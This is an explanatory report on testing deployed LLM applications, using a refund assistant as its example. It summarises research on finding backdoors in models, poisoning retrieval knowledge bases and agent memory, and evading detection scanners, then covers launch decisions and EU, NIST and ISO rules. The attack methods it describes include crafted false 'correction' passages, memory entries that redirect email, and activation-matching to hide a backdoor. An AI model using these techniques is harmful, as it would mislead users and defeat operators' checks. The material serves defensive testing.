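The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could try to prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences. It needs the model's files, so the retailer could run it on a model that it downloads, but not on one that its supplier hosts.

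### Searching for a trigger by trial and error

ToxScreen, by Hughes and colleagues (July 2026), covers a wider range of backdoors. Their triggers include a single token, a longer phrase, references to a politician, a youthful writing style and the mention of a certain person. The researchers assumed that the tester has the model's weights and knows which harm to look for, but has no training data and no clean model to compare it with.

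Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient-based searches, which use the model's weights to calculate which change to a text would make the harmful behaviour more likely, make that change and repeat. They count three of these methods but describe only two, and none recovered a trigger. The searches found ordinary jailbreaks instead. Many texts can make a model misbehave, and the calculation does not favour the one that an attacker planted.

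A much simpler method did better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 candidate triggers into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the harmful behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures count little against the method, because certain backdoors barely worked even with the right trigger.

However, the researchers had put the true trigger among the candidates, along with 24,000 tokens chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. The test therefore shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger on a list, which is much easier than finding one. The researchers also inserted the candidates at the position in the prompt where the trigger was meant to appear, which a real tester would not know.

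The missing step can take a very large number of replies. The ranking took about 3.6 million replies per model. One of the models has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so trying every token would take about 19 million replies, which is a lot but possible. Testing all of the roughly 16 billion pairs of tokens would take more than two trillion replies, and most phrases an attacker might choose are longer than two tokens.

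A candidate that causes harm isn't necessarily a trigger. In one poisoned model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens changed the answer, so ranking first was no evidence that a candidate was the trigger. In another model, 344 candidates ranked above the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is itself suspicious. It might be, but harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so this weakness is a better reason to reject the model than to accuse anyone of poisoning it.

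A calculation on the model's weights had some success in separating triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depends on its usual refusal mechanism. Triggers mostly bypassed that mechanism, unlike most jailbreaks, so the calculation removed most of the false positives. It still needs a list of candidates that includes the trigger or something close to it.

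When a backdoor's trigger is a concept, a tester may find it with a similar input. One backdoor responded to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and also up to 97 per cent of the time to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A tester who tried the names of a few well-known politicians would have found it without guessing the exact phrase.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses this tendency of backdoors to affect related topics. The method needs the suspect model's weights and a second model the tester believes is clean. The tester fine-tunes the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

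For each training prompt, the method takes the difference between the two models' activations at every layer, squares its length and adds up the results. Training minimizes the average of these sums. The tester then gives both models new prompts and adds up the remaining differences across the layers. A large total means the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned.

In the main example, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, and expressions of obsession with other fictional series scored about 3 above. Neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor, but their high scores together hint at what the trigger is. In all eight backdoored models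 the researchers tested, prompts with the real trigger scored about 7 standard deviations or more above normal.

ToxScreen's caveat also applies here, though less strongly. Most of the 518 groups were general, but the researchers had asked for a few that were close to the triggers. A tester would need a collection of prompts broad enough to happen to include something related to the trigger. That is plausible if the trigger is a topic such as Harry Potter, but unlikely if it is an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related topics.

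The clean model also has to be similar to the suspect model. When the researchers used one from a different family, the scores for trigger prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and few or no relevant groups reached the top ten. The method produces a top ten even when the suspect model is clean, so a person has to judge whether the results are evidence of poisoning.

An attacker who knows about activation matching could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor, the Harry Potter one, which then worked at most 48 per cent of the time instead of always. Hughes and colleagues used a similar technique to plant backdoors that made a model's tone negative, and in two small models these still worked 79 to 93 per cent of the time. They did not check whether activation matching would have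 detected these backdoors, so it isn't clear how well it would work against a careful attacker.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, that a backdoored model readily repeats its poisoned examples. They drew 512 short samples from their Harry Potter model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire". The scanner looks for recurring strings, so it would have had almost nothing to analyze.

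This doesn't show that the scanner would have failed, because the sampling was different. Haselhorst and colleagues used one setting and stopped after 30 tokens, while the scanner uses 510 settings, some of which strongly favour the model's most likely text. The trigger also appeared in only about 5 per cent of their model's training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, and it had no fixed wording. Any of these differences could explain the result. The experiment is still a reason for the retailer not to rely on a clean scan, because the retailer's data would contain an even smaller share of poison.

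### Testing a code model from the outside

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that needs only black-box access. It relies on the fact that many backdoored models tend to write the rest of the planted code once they have its first token, even without the trigger.

To use CodeScan, a tester names a type of security flaw and supplies 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code, each ending where a programmer could introduce that flaw. CodeScan adds the same token to all 20, has the model being tested complete them, and repeats this with one token after another. It then compares the structure of the completions, ignoring details such as variable names. If the same structure keeps appearing, an LLM judges whether it contains the flaw.

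Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most of them poisoned. It achieved an F1 score of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poisoned models detected with the share of alarms that were correct. CodeScan raised false alarms on an average of 7.4 per cent of clean models. A scan took about an hour.

The result is impressive for a method without access to the model's weights, but the tester has to know what to look for. The researchers scanned for the same flaws they had planted, and a model poisoned to produce some other flaw would pass the scan. The tester also has to be able to write the beginning of the model's output, which is natural when a model completes code but isn't allowed by many chat services.

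New scanners often perform worse when people other than their developers test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, detected fewer backdoors in their models than the original papers had reported. When Yan and colleagues tested BAIT on code models, it recovered the planted code in only 43 per cent of 84 poisoned models, even though they gave it the first token of that code. Microsoft's scanner and CodeScan may also perform worse on backdoors that their developers did not choose.

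### What the retailer can test with black-box access

| Test | Training data | Model's weights | Clean reference model | Knowledge of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance against acceptance criteria | No | No | No, but it makes small shifts visible | Yes, and the test must contain the trigger |
| Duplicate checks and text filters | Yes | No | No | Helpful for comparing outcomes |
| Training with and without a source | Yes | No, if the supplier offers fine-tuning | The version trained without the source | No |
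| Anthropic's probes | No | Yes | No | No, but the input must contain the trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | Yes | No | For the final score |
| Ranking of candidates in ToxScreen | No | No | No | Yes, and the list must contain the trigger |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes | No, but some prompts must be related to the trigger |
| CodeScan | No | No | No | Yes, the type of flaw |

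If the supplier hosts the model, the retailer can't use the probes, Microsoft's scanner or activation matching. It can still rank candidate triggers, which only requires sending messages and reading the replies. It also has an advantage over the testers in ToxScreen, because it can draw its candidates from the 20,000 conversations, which would include any trigger with fixed wording that someone planted there.

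Suppose software discards everyday expressions and finds 5,000 other phrases that each occur in at least 20 conversations, the smallest number of examples that worked for Souly and colleagues. The testers add each phrase to two invalid claims and send them to the assistant. A trigger that works 80 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of causing at least one refund. If the assistant normally pays 2 per cent of invalid claims, about 200 harmless phrases will also produce a refund. The testers then try every phrase that produced a refund on 20 more invalid claims. A real trigger should produce about 16 refunds, and a harmless phrase should usually produce none or one.

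The whole search takes about 14,000 messages and costs at most 2,800 euros at the retailer's limit of 0.20 euros per conversation. It would miss a trigger that is a topic or a writing style, or one that consists of everyday words. An attacker has some reason to avoid everyday words, though, because customers would keep setting off the backdoor by accident.

This search does not cover backdoors that were in the supplier's model before fine-tuning, because the retailer has no list of phrases from the pretraining data. The retailer can ask which backdoor tests the supplier ran, on which version of the model and with what result. If the supplier has no answer, the retailer could switch to a model whose weights it can download and scan.

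## How are knowledge bases and agent memory tested for planted content?

Scanning a model cannot reveal a false document in the refund assistant's knowledge base, because the model never trained on that document. When someone adds a document, software splits it into passages and gives each passage an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a customer asks a question, the search retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding. A planted document can therefore change answers as soon as the software has processed it, without retraining the model.

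A planted document may contain hidden instructions, which the prompt injection tests cover, or just a false statement, for example that customers can return kettles for 90 days when the real period is 30. A filter that looks for commands will miss the false statement, because it is worded like a real policy.

### Planting a false returns policy

OWASP has testers plant a document by a route a real attacker could use, such as a wiki edit, a shared drive or a comment on a support ticket. Suppose the refund assistant's knowledge base also imports answers that customers post on product pages. On the test copy of the shop, the testers post an answer saying that kettles have a 90-day returns period. If a moderator or filter rejects it, they record the rejection and try another route.

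The testers then wait for the normal import to run, because it might drop the answer or cut it in half. Next, they send the search software 100 real customer questions about returns and check how often the planted passage is among the results. They put the same questions to the assistant only after this check.

This order matters when the assistant gives the right deadline, because the testers need to know whether the model rejected the false passage or never received it. If it never received the passage, an attacker might succeed just by rewording it. The testers also need the assistant's answers from before the passage was planted, since it may sometimes get the deadline wrong without it.

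An attacker doesn't have to guess customers' exact questions. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes false rules planted among only 60 policy rules and written to rank highly for every type of question.

### How often planted passages change answers

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked three public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages each. For each collection, they chose 100 questions and a false answer to each one, then planted five short passages per question. Each planted passage contained the question, so that the search would find it, and a few sentences supporting the false answer. The language model PaLM 2 gave the false answer to between 91 and 99 per cent of the questions, depending on the collection.

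The false answer appeared most often when the passage contained both the question and the false sentences. On the Natural Questions dataset, the search always found passages that contained only the question, but they produced the false answer 3 per cent of the time. Passages with only the false sentences produced it 69 per cent of the time, and passages with both produced it 97 per cent of the time.

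The application in this experiment gave the model only five passages per question, so the five planted ones usually left no room for a correct one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones in the search results. The experiment therefore shows that a model will repeat a falsehood when it sees almost nothing else, which is less worrying than the success rates suggest.

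*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested the harder case of a single planted passage among many genuine ones, using GPT-5-mini and 921 questions from Natural Questions. One version of the passage stated the false answer plainly, and the other was written as a correction that dismissed other sources as outdated. The table covers only questions that the application normally answered correctly and where the planted passage reached the model.

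| Type of application | Fooled by the plain passage | Fooled by the "correction" |
|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Model that works through about 2,600 passages with code | 16.1% | 24.4% |

With a single search, the plain passage reached the model for only about 61.5 per cent of questions, so it changed about 31 per cent of the answers overall. The "correction" nearly always reached the model. It's unclear why the third type of application did best. It may reason better about contradictions, or one false passage may carry less weight among 2,600. As Korn points out, the plain passage also resembles an honest mistake, such as an old policy that nobody removed, so the retailer has reason to run this test even if it doesn't expect an attack.

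These are encyclopedia passages and questions with one short answer, which are not much like a returns policy. Newer attacks often use the same material. *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses PoisonedRAG's three question sets and mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The size of the collection may matter too. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the knowledge base grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. A retailer with a few dozen policy documents may be more exposed than tests on large collections suggest.

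*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) used more realistic material, including 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. The attack needed the search to return two planted documents together, which happened in 38 per cent of 50 attempts. Adding ordinary keyword search to the embedding search reduced this to zero. Attacks designed to beat both kinds of search succeeded 20 to 44 per cent of the time, although Thornton ran them on a sample of only 2,000 posts.

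Thornton also tested a collection of 156,777 documents from a network security company. Planted documents written for other collections never came up in the search, while those adapted to this collection always ranked first or second. The test covered only three scenarios, but it suggests that testing the refund assistant with ready-made documents from a public repository could be misleading. Those documents may fail only because they were written for a different knowledge base.

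### Scoring answers and testing filters

Many studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the assistant rejects it, as in "one page mentions 90 days, but the policy is 30." Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 questions and gave the results to a small Llama 3 model. The false answer appeared in 60 replies, but an LLM judge found that only 35 endorsed it.

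The choice of rule also changed which defences seemed to work. One published filter looked useless by the count of replies containing the false answer, which stayed at 60, but it cut endorsements of that answer from 35 to 11. An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements to 61. A larger or newer model might respond better, but the retailer should measure the effect of such an instruction before adding it to its system prompt.

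Filters can also score well because the planted text in the test is easy to spot. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences and found that at least eight used planted passages containing the exact question, as PoisonedRAG's do. Genuine documents rarely contain the exact question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from PoisonedRAG's passages, the search still found 93 per cent of them, but the share that one filter missed rose from 19 to 76 per cent.

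Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the filter as deployed. A filter that removed every document would catch every planted one, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The refund assistant's testers should write false policies that match the real ones in style and length, and count how many real passages the filter removes.

### Documents that customers may not see

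The knowledge base might also hold staff guidelines on which claims to check for fraud. Applications commonly restrict access to such documents by labelling each passage with who may read it, or by keeping separate search indexes for different groups, according to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026).

To test these restrictions, OWASP has testers bypass the model and query the search software with a customer's login. The test fails if the search returns a staff-only passage, even if the assistant would decline to quote it. OWASP also recommends trying to reconstruct documents from their stored embeddings, as someone with a stolen database backup might.

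Testers should include innocent questions. In an example from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a junior developer asks about a project's financial risks and receives material from a restricted salary file because the search never checked the developer's permissions. A log of each user, question and returned document would reveal the error.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting such systems, reports that leakage between customers fell from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries when the database itself enforced permissions. This result alone is weak evidence, since a system that leaks 0.2 per cent of the time would show no leaks in 1,000 queries about one time in seven. The better reason to prefer this design is that ordinary code applies the same rule every time. In contrast, the survey describes confidentiality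 filters whose detection rate dropped to about 74 per cent when users left out project names. Database enforcement still depends on correct labels, so testers should compare the labels with the permissions on the original files.

### Forged dates and deleted documents

Next, OWASP has testers forge details such as a document's date, author or source. The refund assistant's testers could upload the 90-day policy once without these details, once with today's date, and once with the legal department as its author. If the assistant repeats the false deadline more often in the last two cases, it is relying on fields that an attacker can fill in. The retailer could have the import software set these fields from the uploader's login instead.

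OWASP gives no measured rates for this test. Korn's "corrections" are the closest evidence, though they claimed to be current in their text rather than in a date field. *ToxicRAG* (2026) similarly presents its single planted document as an update to existing knowledge. The testers should therefore try a false policy that claims to replace all earlier ones.

Finally, the testers delete the false policy and ask the same questions again, because the search index or a cache (a temporary store of recent results) may still hold a copy. They repeat the check after correcting a document and after restricting one to staff, and record how long each change takes to affect the assistant's answers. If the index updates only once a week, the assistant could still answer "90 days" up to a week after staff delete the policy.

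### Memories planted in one conversation and used in another

Deleting a document doesn't remove what the assistant has already saved from it. If a customer forwards a forged delivery notice saying that their account has 90 days for all returns, the assistant may save the claim in its summary without recording that it came from a stranger.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested memory poisoning in three stages: whether an assistant saves a false memory from a document, whether it retrieves that memory in a new conversation, and whether the memory then changes what it does. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of the false memories about preferences and behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 per cent. Of the memories meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 per cent.

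The six models retrieved a false memory 90 to 98 per cent of the time when the new request was on a related topic, but only 3 to 18 per cent when it was on an unrelated one. A tester who plants a false promise about returns and then asks about opening hours will probably see no effect. For related requests, the whole attack succeeded 41 to 74 per cent of the time with memories about behaviour, and 3 to 66 per cent with memories about actions.

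The result also depends heavily on the attack. An earlier attack got GPT-5.5 to save only 4.2 per cent of the memories about behaviour, so a tester using only that attack would have called the model nearly immune. Pulipaka and colleagues then tried 25 attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the test confirms that the weakness exists in real products but doesn't show a typical success rate.

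A planted memory can look like ordinary information rather than a command. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email which says that a colleague's address has changed, so that the assistant later sends confidential messages to the attacker. Across the agents tested, about 98 per cent of such attacks got into memory and about 60 per cent later took effect.

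*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one planted text through long series of tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. One system, Graphiti, saved the text nearly every time but returned it in only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts that left the text out. Testers therefore have to check what the assistant retrieves as well as what it stores.

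Planted entries can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did, and that record becomes a second planted entry. In a strengthened attack on the memory system A-MEM, later copies were present in about 63 per cent of the tasks where planted content came back. After deleting a false memory, testers should search for copies and run the later conversations again.

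The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. It then affected 5.3 per cent of later tasks with the memory system Memora, the highest rate among the systems tested, and none with Letta. But with Memora it still worked at least once in 45 per cent of the series. The refund assistant's testers should fill its memory with a realistic number of past conversations and report both the share of tasks affected and the share of series in which the attack worked at least once.

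Companies already try to plant memories in commercial assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies in 14 industries, in links sent by email. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, including one that sold security products.

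Microsoft gives no success rate for these attempts. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier problems in its own Copilot. If a link can open the refund assistant with a message already typed in, the testers should also try to plant a memory that way.

Defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). Pulipaka and colleagues tested several ways to stop assistants saving planted memories. With one set of instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved 6 per cent of the planted memories about behaviour, down from 95 per cent, but it saved 65 per cent once the attack was adapted. With simpler instructions and tags that mark outside text as untrusted, Kimi saved about 3 per cent under both the original and adapted attacks, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 56 per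 cent under the adapted attack. Torres and colleagues combine rules on what an agent may save with a check on what it retrieves, and report a large drop in successful attacks.

The retailer has a simpler option, because a refund assistant needs to remember very little. The assistant could save only the order number and the outcome of each claim, which ordinary code can copy from the order database. Testers would check this by forwarding the forged delivery notice, starting a new conversation and claiming a refund on day 60.

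## Who decides whether an application may launch, and what does the law require?

After these tests, the retailer has a list of faults in the refund assistant, and someone has to decide which ones the developers must fix before launch. Companies usually rate each fault by severity (how much harm it would do) and likelihood (how often it would happen). They then fix what they can, retest, and decide whether to accept the remaining faults.

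### Three findings on the refund assistant

Suppose the testers report these findings:

| Finding | Test result | Severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reveals a stranger's address | 3 of 100 attempts | High, because nobody can take the address back | Blocks the launch |
| The assistant pays invented damage claims | 12 of 100 attempts by skilled testers | Medium, at up to 200 euros a time | Lower refund limit |
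| The assistant reveals its system prompt | 60 of 100 attempts | Low, because the prompt contains no secrets | Accepted |

Many companies score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The address leak might then get 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, while the system prompt leak gets 2 for severity and 5 for likelihood. Both would score 10, although the address leak could put a person in danger and the system prompt leak is only slightly embarrassing. The retailer can avoid treating them alike by deciding beforehand that certain harms block the launch however rarely they occur in tests.

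Engineers can fix the address leak completely by changing the order lookup so that it returns only the logged-in customer's orders. The testers then call the lookup directly with other customers' order numbers and repeat the 100 attempts through the chat. If none of the direct calls returns an order, this finding no longer blocks the launch, even though the model is as easy to manipulate as before.

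The invented claims are harder to detect, because no software can tell from a chat whether a kettle is broken. The retailer can still reduce the loss by lowering the limit for automatic payments from 200 to 50 euros. If fraudsters make 200 attempts a month and always claim the maximum, the assistant pays 24 of them, which costs 4,800 euros at the higher limit and 1,200 euros at the lower one. With the lower limit, staff have to decide about 400 honest claims a month between 50 and 200 euros, which costs 2,000 euros at 5 euros each. The net saving is therefore 1,600 euros a month, and the lower limit saves money as long as there are more than about 110 fraudulent attempts a month.

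This calculation assumes that staff catch the larger false claims. OWASP also recommends testing human oversight by checking whether urgent wording, confusing information or a long queue of approvals leads reviewers to approve a bad request. The retailer's testers could mix invented 180-euro claims into a busy day's work and count how many the staff approve.

A customer who reads the system prompt gains no new powers, because the payment code enforces the refund limit, but the prompt might still reveal something useful to a fraudster. If it mentioned that the assistant asks for a photo only when a claim exceeds 40 euros, a fraudster would claim 39. Before anyone accepts the finding about the system prompt, the testers should repeat the invented claims with the prompt in front of them and see whether more than 12 in 100 succeed.

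### Accepting the remaining risk

The lower limit still leaves an expected loss of 1,200 euros a month. Twelve successes in 100 attempts are also compatible with a true rate of 20 per cent, so the loss could be 2,000 euros. A named person has to accept this risk. This could reasonably be the head of customer service if that department's budget covers the refunds. The developer is a poor choice, especially if a bonus depends on the launch date, and a committee can leave nobody feeling responsible.

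A manager can accept a loss of the retailer's own money more easily than harm to someone else. If the assistant leaks an address, the person who lives there suffers the consequences but had no say in the decision to launch.

The written record should include the tested version, the reason for accepting each risk, and the changes that would reopen the decision. For example, the acceptance of the system prompt finding should lapse if anyone adds a password or discount code to the prompt. The record should also list what nobody tested, which for the refund assistant might include conversations in Polish, photos attached to claims, and backdoors in the supplier's model.

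### In-house and independent testers

Employees know the application and can test it every day. A developer at the retailer already knows that courier notes reach the model through the order lookup, while an outsider might spend two days of a ten-day contract finding this out. Employees can also read the code and the customer records without a long negotiation over confidentiality.

Some evidence suggests that inside knowledge improves attacks. In a trial described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the testing firm Advai attacked an agent that checks messages for scams. Advai's testers could refine their attacks once they knew how each step of the agent passed its work to the next.

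The case against relying on employees is that they may want the launch to go ahead, or may share the developers' mistaken assumptions. Direct comparisons of in-house and outside teams on the same application are rare, so the evidence is mostly indirect. For example, two backdoor scanners did worse in other researchers' tests than in their developers' own. Paradox.ai's annual penetration tests missed the account that two outside researchers later got into.

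Hiring an outside firm doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the client pays the firm and decides whether to hire it again. A firm that also sells repairs or monitoring has the opposite incentive, to make the faults sound serious.

Specialists can also be wrong. In a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation, the co-founder of one testing firm writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to be 99.99 per cent confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time. If the trials are independent, 10,000 prompts have only a 63 per cent chance of producing such a failure, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000.

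The retailer could have its own staff run the regular tests and hire an outside firm to attack the finished assistant before launch, with full access to the design documents. If it can't afford an outside firm, employees from another department are still more likely than the developers to notice a bad assumption.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore tried out independent testing on a larger scale in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Two of the applications had two testing firms each, and one firm only gave advice. The 33 participants included banks, a hospital and an airport, and about half were based in Singapore.

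The rules excluded prototypes and paperwork reviews. Each application had to use at least one large language model and be live or intended for release. The testers had to come from outside the organisation and examine the whole application, not just its model.

Each organisation first chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate or inconsistent answers ranked highest, followed by breaches of industry rules and unsafe content. For Changi Airport's customer chatbot, one firm tried to provoke harmful replies, while another simulated many kinds of traveller and counted the questions that the chatbot wrongly refused.

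At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended when patients should return for a check-up. The testing firm compared the final recommendation with a doctor's and also checked the facts that the model had extracted. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what the recommendation should have been. The firm could then trace a wrong recommendation to a misread report or a misapplied guideline. The extra checks used ordinary code, so they didn't depend on an LLM judge.

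Most projects used a few hundred test cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The most common difficulty was finding or generating suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 projects reported. Five had trouble with confidentiality, privacy or security rules, which sometimes kept testers from accessing the system prompt or even the application. Another five had slow or limited technical access, four struggled to get enough of the experts' time, and three couldn't get repeatable results.

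These difficulties support the argument that outsiders lack access, although in-house testers would also have had to find test data. The pilot can't show whether outside testers found faults that employees had missed, because the AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the test results. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users, so the pilot mostly involved testing after launch.

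Participants asked for common standards and a way to accredit testing firms. Singapore has continued the scheme as an ongoing programme since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* covers five risks and includes advice on how much testing is enough and which scores are acceptable.

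### The EU AI Act's testing duties

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be tested before release, but those duties don't apply yet. They fall mainly on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system (or has it developed) and releases it under its own name.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. These resemble the retailer's acceptance criteria for accuracy and wrong refusals. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement matters because accepted risks can combine, as the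 leaked system prompt and the invented claims do.

The Act sets no passing score, so two providers of similar systems could choose quite different thresholds and both argue that they had complied. Zhou criticizes a similar gap in health regulators' guidance on AI, which describes what companies must demonstrate but not how to test it.

Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article also covers inputs designed to make a model fail, which seems to include prompt injection. It doesn't prescribe a particular test for backdoors, and no existing scanner could prove that a model has none. A provider could show that it recorded where its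 training data came from, checked the data for suspicious repetition and asked its supplier about backdoor tests.

A July 2026 amendment should make this last step easier. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must then share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so some providers may add that condition to their terms.

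The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 9 and 15, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The listed fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

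| Application | Do Articles 9 and 15 cover it? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | No | |
| Tool that drafts product descriptions | No | |
| Search assistant for a company's own manuals | No | |
| Chatbot that evaluates job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| System that scores people's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component of a lift that needs outside certification | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

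The table shows the usual outcome, which can change if an application is used for a different purpose. If the retailer let the refund assistant decide which customers could pay for a coffee machine in instalments, the assistant would be assessing their creditworthiness and would probably become a high-risk system.

A high-risk system released before these dates comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. These terms give companies a reason to release early and then change as little as possible, which could discourage useful repairs.

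The Act rarely requires an independent tester. Among the stand-alone systems, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the European Parliament and Council. The provider of a recruitment system, for example, can carry out its own assessment.

Other laws already apply to the refund assistant. The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendment did not postpone it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to secure personal data, which includes regularly testing their security measures where appropriate. Consumer law also applies, so the retailer may be liable for what its assistant promises, much as Air Canada was.

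### NIST and ISO documents

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations measure how a system performs in conditions similar to its intended use, evaluate its security, and document the risks they can't or won't measure. It then calls for someone to decide whether deployment should go ahead. For regular assessments, it recommends independent assessors or internal experts who did not directly develop the system. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use.

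ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires risk assessments, assigned responsibilities, internal audits and management approval of residual risks. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate applies to the management system, so a certified company could still release an assistant that reveals addresses in 3 of 100 attempts.

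The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing itself. Part 2, published in 2025, explains how to apply ISO's existing software testing standards to AI systems. ISO has planned further parts, including one on red teaming. The series would help the retailer plan and document its tests, but it can't supply a threshold for wrongly refused refunds.

No general law requires the retailer to follow either ISO document. A contract can make them binding, for example if a large customer buys only from certified suppliers. They can also influence public schemes. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the principles behind Singapore's programme correspond to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act.

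### Banking

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has set binding rules on testing for banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, whether or not a system uses AI. All but the smallest firms must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. A bank's assistant that could approve payments would probably count as part of such a system.

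The testers may be employees, but they must be independent, and the bank must prevent conflicts of interest. Supervisors also select certain firms that must undergo a more demanding penetration test on live systems at least every three years. A firm that uses its own staff for these tests must hire outside testers for every third one, and banks that the EU classes as significant must always use outside testers. The rules thus require the most outside testing where a failure would do the most damage, while letting employees do the routine work.

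These rules concern security and resilience, however, and not the accuracy of an assistant's answers.

### How many organisations test AI before using it

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) suggests that security checks have become much more common. In its survey, 64 per cent of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Of all respondents, 40 per cent reported periodic reviews, 24 per cent reported a single assessment, and about a third reported no process.

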